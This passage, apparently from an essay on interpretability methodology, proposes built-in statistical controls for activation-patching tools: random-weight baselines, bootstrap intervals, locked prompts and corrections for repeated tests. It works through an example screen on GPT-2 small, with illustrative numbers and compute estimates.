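**Null baselines.** Comparisons with random-weight models have already changed the interpretation of several probing results, which is good evidence that they catch mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other null models for narrower questions. For example, randomising only one block of layers tests whether the training of that block matters, and a partly trained copy shows whether an effect was present earlier in training.

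Patching grids need a baseline because two of their brightest cells are no evidence of anything the model has learned, which newcomers are unlikely to guess. Suppose two prompts differ in a single token. Copying the clean activation at that token before the first layer makes the corrupted run identical to the clean one, so the score is exactly 1. Copying the activation at the last token after the final layer also gives exactly the clean answer. Both results hold for any transformer, even one with random weights, and showing a random-weight grid next to the real one would make this obvious.

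A tool that runs 100 prompts can report how often an effect occurs. If steering backfires on a third of prompts, 100 independent prompts will usually measure that rate to within about nine percentage points. The tool can also bootstrap the saved scores to put an interval around the average without rerunning the model. If the prompts come from only a few templates, it should resample whole templates, because resampling individual prompts would make the result look too certain.

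Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating a circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling the circuit stable only if the average Jaccard overlap exceeds 0.8. They describe this as a tentative guideline for the field to discuss. The threshold is demanding, since the overlap in their own resampling experiments averaged 0.561 across models and tasks.

Large circuits can pass the bar by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 89% of a model's connections would have an overlap of about 0.8, so a tool should apply the bar only to reasonably small circuits. A biased method can also pass by finding the same wrong circuit 100 times. The compute needed for resampling depends on the search method. If the method averages a score for each prompt, the tool can reuse the saved scores. With the slow search in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which took nearly ten GPU-hours per circuit,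 100 resamples would take almost 1,000 GPU-hours.

**Locked prompts.** A tool could keep some prompts hidden until the user has written down a claim. The best evidence for this comes from Zgraggen's experiment with charts, in which testing on fresh data removed most of the students' false discoveries. But locking the prompts once is not enough, because a user whose claim fails can reword it and try again. If a user tests 20 false claims at the 5% level, each on its own fresh set of prompts, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

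**A log and a correction for repeated looks.** The tool therefore has to count the attempts. It can't know in advance how many there will be, but it can make the threshold stricter each time. One simple rule allows half of the 5% for the first test, half of what remains for the second, and so on:

0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.00625 + … = 0.05

The chance of any false positive stays below 5% however many tests the user runs, but later tests become very hard to pass, with a threshold of about 0.00005 by the tenth. Statisticians have developed less strict methods for A/B tests and interactive data exploration. In one of them, alpha-investing, each significant result gives the user some extra error allowance for later tests.

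The log would be useful even without a formal correction. It could supply the pilot history that Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose, and a shared result could carry a note that it was the user's 47th run that day. Readers would then learn how much searching came before the result without seeing the private prompts.

Mahale proposes that anyone who submits a circuit as regulatory evidence should list every defensible setting, with a source for each, and report how many of the resulting specifications support the claim. A regulator that tolerates 10% disagreement would accept the claim only if at least 90% of the specifications supported it. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which setting is correct. In Mahale's grid, the most common claim had 41.1% support, below even the loosest standard considered, 80%.

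The 41.1% excludes specifications that produced no circuit. Including them lowers the share that supports the most common claim to 20% (3,107 of 15,840). An analyst could also raise the share by listing only settings that are likely to agree. A tool maker who publishes the list and fixes it before seeing anyone's results would be harder to suspect of this.

### A patching screen with the controls switched on

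These controls could fit into one default screen. Suppose a user wants to know which parts of GPT-2 small supply the city in sentences about landmarks. The model has 156 components to test (144 attention heads and 12 MLPs). The user supplies one pair of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and the tool adds 99 pairs about other landmarks in several sentence structures. It then patches each component in every pair.

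The tool scores each component by how much of the gap it repairs in logit difference and in probability. These metrics won't work for the baseline, because a model with random weights has no preference for "Paris" and there is no meaningful gap to repair. The tool therefore adds a third metric that applies to any model:

prediction restored = 1 − (distance from patched to clean prediction) / (distance from corrupted to clean prediction)

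The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The score is 1 if patching fully restores the clean prediction and 0 if it changes nothing.

The user might then see this (the numbers are invented):

| Component | Logit difference repaired, with 95% interval | Probability repaired | Prediction restored | Specifications in which it counts | Random models that match it |
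|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 20 |
| B | 0.14 (0.06–0.22) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 4 of 9 | 17 of 20 |
| C | 0.12 (0.11–0.13) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 20 |

The nine specifications combine the three metrics with thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. On a single metric with a threshold of 0.10, all three components would have counted as important. The screen casts doubt on B and C. B's effect varies so much between prompts that its true average could be below the threshold, and the effect also depends on the metric. C's effect is precisely estimated and fairly consistent across metrics, but nearly half of the random models have a component with an effect as large.

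The last column compares each component with the *best* component in each random model, because the user will search all 156 for the highest scores. Testing each component separately would require a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/156. With n random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching that threshold would take 3,119 models. With the comparison to the best component, 20 random models are enough to give component A a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05.

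The user now writes a claim, such as "A supplies the city in sentences about landmarks", and the tool tests it on 100 locked pairs. The whole process takes this many runs of a model:

| Step | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted runs for 100 pairs | 200 |
| Patching 156 components in each pair | 15,600 |
| Extra metrics, thresholds and intervals | 0 |
| The same screen on 20 random-weight models | 316,000 |
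| Testing one claim on 100 locked pairs | 300 |
| **Total** | **332,100** |

A single patch by hand takes three runs, and the screen takes about 110,000 times as many. On a small model, that is still little computation. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so with 124 million weights and ten-token prompts, a GPU that manages 10 trillion operations a second would finish the screen in under a minute and a half. An exact search over all of GPT-2 small's connections would take about 6.5 million runs for the same 100 pairs, by Méloux's formula.

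The random baseline takes much longer to run on large models. Suppose the tool treats the attention and the MLP in each layer of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model as separate units, for a total of 252. At 1,000 trillion operations a second, screening the real model would take about three and a half minutes, and screening the 20 random copies would take over an hour. The server would also need space for those copies. Running each random model on ten pairs instead of 100 would cut the baseline's compute by 90%. It would also make the random models' scores noisier, which would tend to raise their best scores and make the test stricter. The null models in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* take less compute and may be a better choice for models of this size.

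Even this screen has a questionable default. It only restores clean activations in the corrupted run, so every user will miss the pairs of components in Heimersheim and Nanda's thought experiment that work only together. Also putting corrupted activations into the clean run would add 15,600 runs on the real model, which is little compute compared with what the baseline requires.

### False rigour and friction

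Even if component A passes every test, the screen has not proved the claim. A could be one of two routes to the answer, or it could pass along a city that an earlier component looked up. The screen also doesn't test whether the claim holds for birthplaces or other models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing false positives "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may remain after a finding outperforms every null model.

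There is some evidence that people reward the preregistration label. In van den Akker's sample, preregistered papers averaged more citations (18.3 against 15.1) and appeared in journals with higher impact factors, although their share of positive results was no lower. Their larger samples may explain some of this attention, and their authors may have differed in other ways. Still, a green tick beside a patching result could give it more credibility than it deserves. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a similar problem with journalists, who may report a study as established fact when its authors meant it as a contribution to a debate. A tool can reduce this risk by showing the numbers instead of a tick and printing the untested alternatives beside the claim.

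Mahale's results suggest that tool makers can't solve the problem by standardising one setting, since most pairs of specifications still disagreed when even the most influential choice was fixed. The screen instead varies several settings and shows the spread of results. But it varies only the settings its designer thought of, and its nine specifications are very few compared with Mahale's thousands.

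The most practical objection to built-in controls is that users may leave. Someone who wants to see whether one patch turns "Rome" into "Paris" won't wait an hour for 20 random copies of a huge model. They could switch to a faster tool or ask an AI agent to write the code without the controls. If only the hurried users leave, the tool's statistics will improve without any improvement across the field.

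The tool could avoid much of this by keeping single patches instant and running the full screen only when a user exports or shares a result. The delay would then come when other people might start to rely on the finding. A user who doesn't want to wait could still share the result, labeled "controls not run".

It is hard to predict how many users would accept such a default. Psychologists gave up varimax while Excel's date conversion kept damaging gene lists, but the surveys that recorded this did not assign researchers to different defaults. The operator of an interpretability tool could do so by giving half of its new users the screen by default and the other half the same screen as an option, then testing both groups' claims on locked prompts. The operator should also count how many people stop using each version, since a default that improves the remaining claims by driving away half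 the users may not be worth having.

Defaults in a web interface only constrain the people who use it, but journals and conferences can also set requirements for people who write their own code or have an agent write it. Vaccaro wants reviewers to ask how many configurations the authors tested, and authors who didn't preregister to explain why and describe their search in full. If an agent kept a complete log, its user could report the exact number of configurations tested and would have no good reason to leave it out of the paper.
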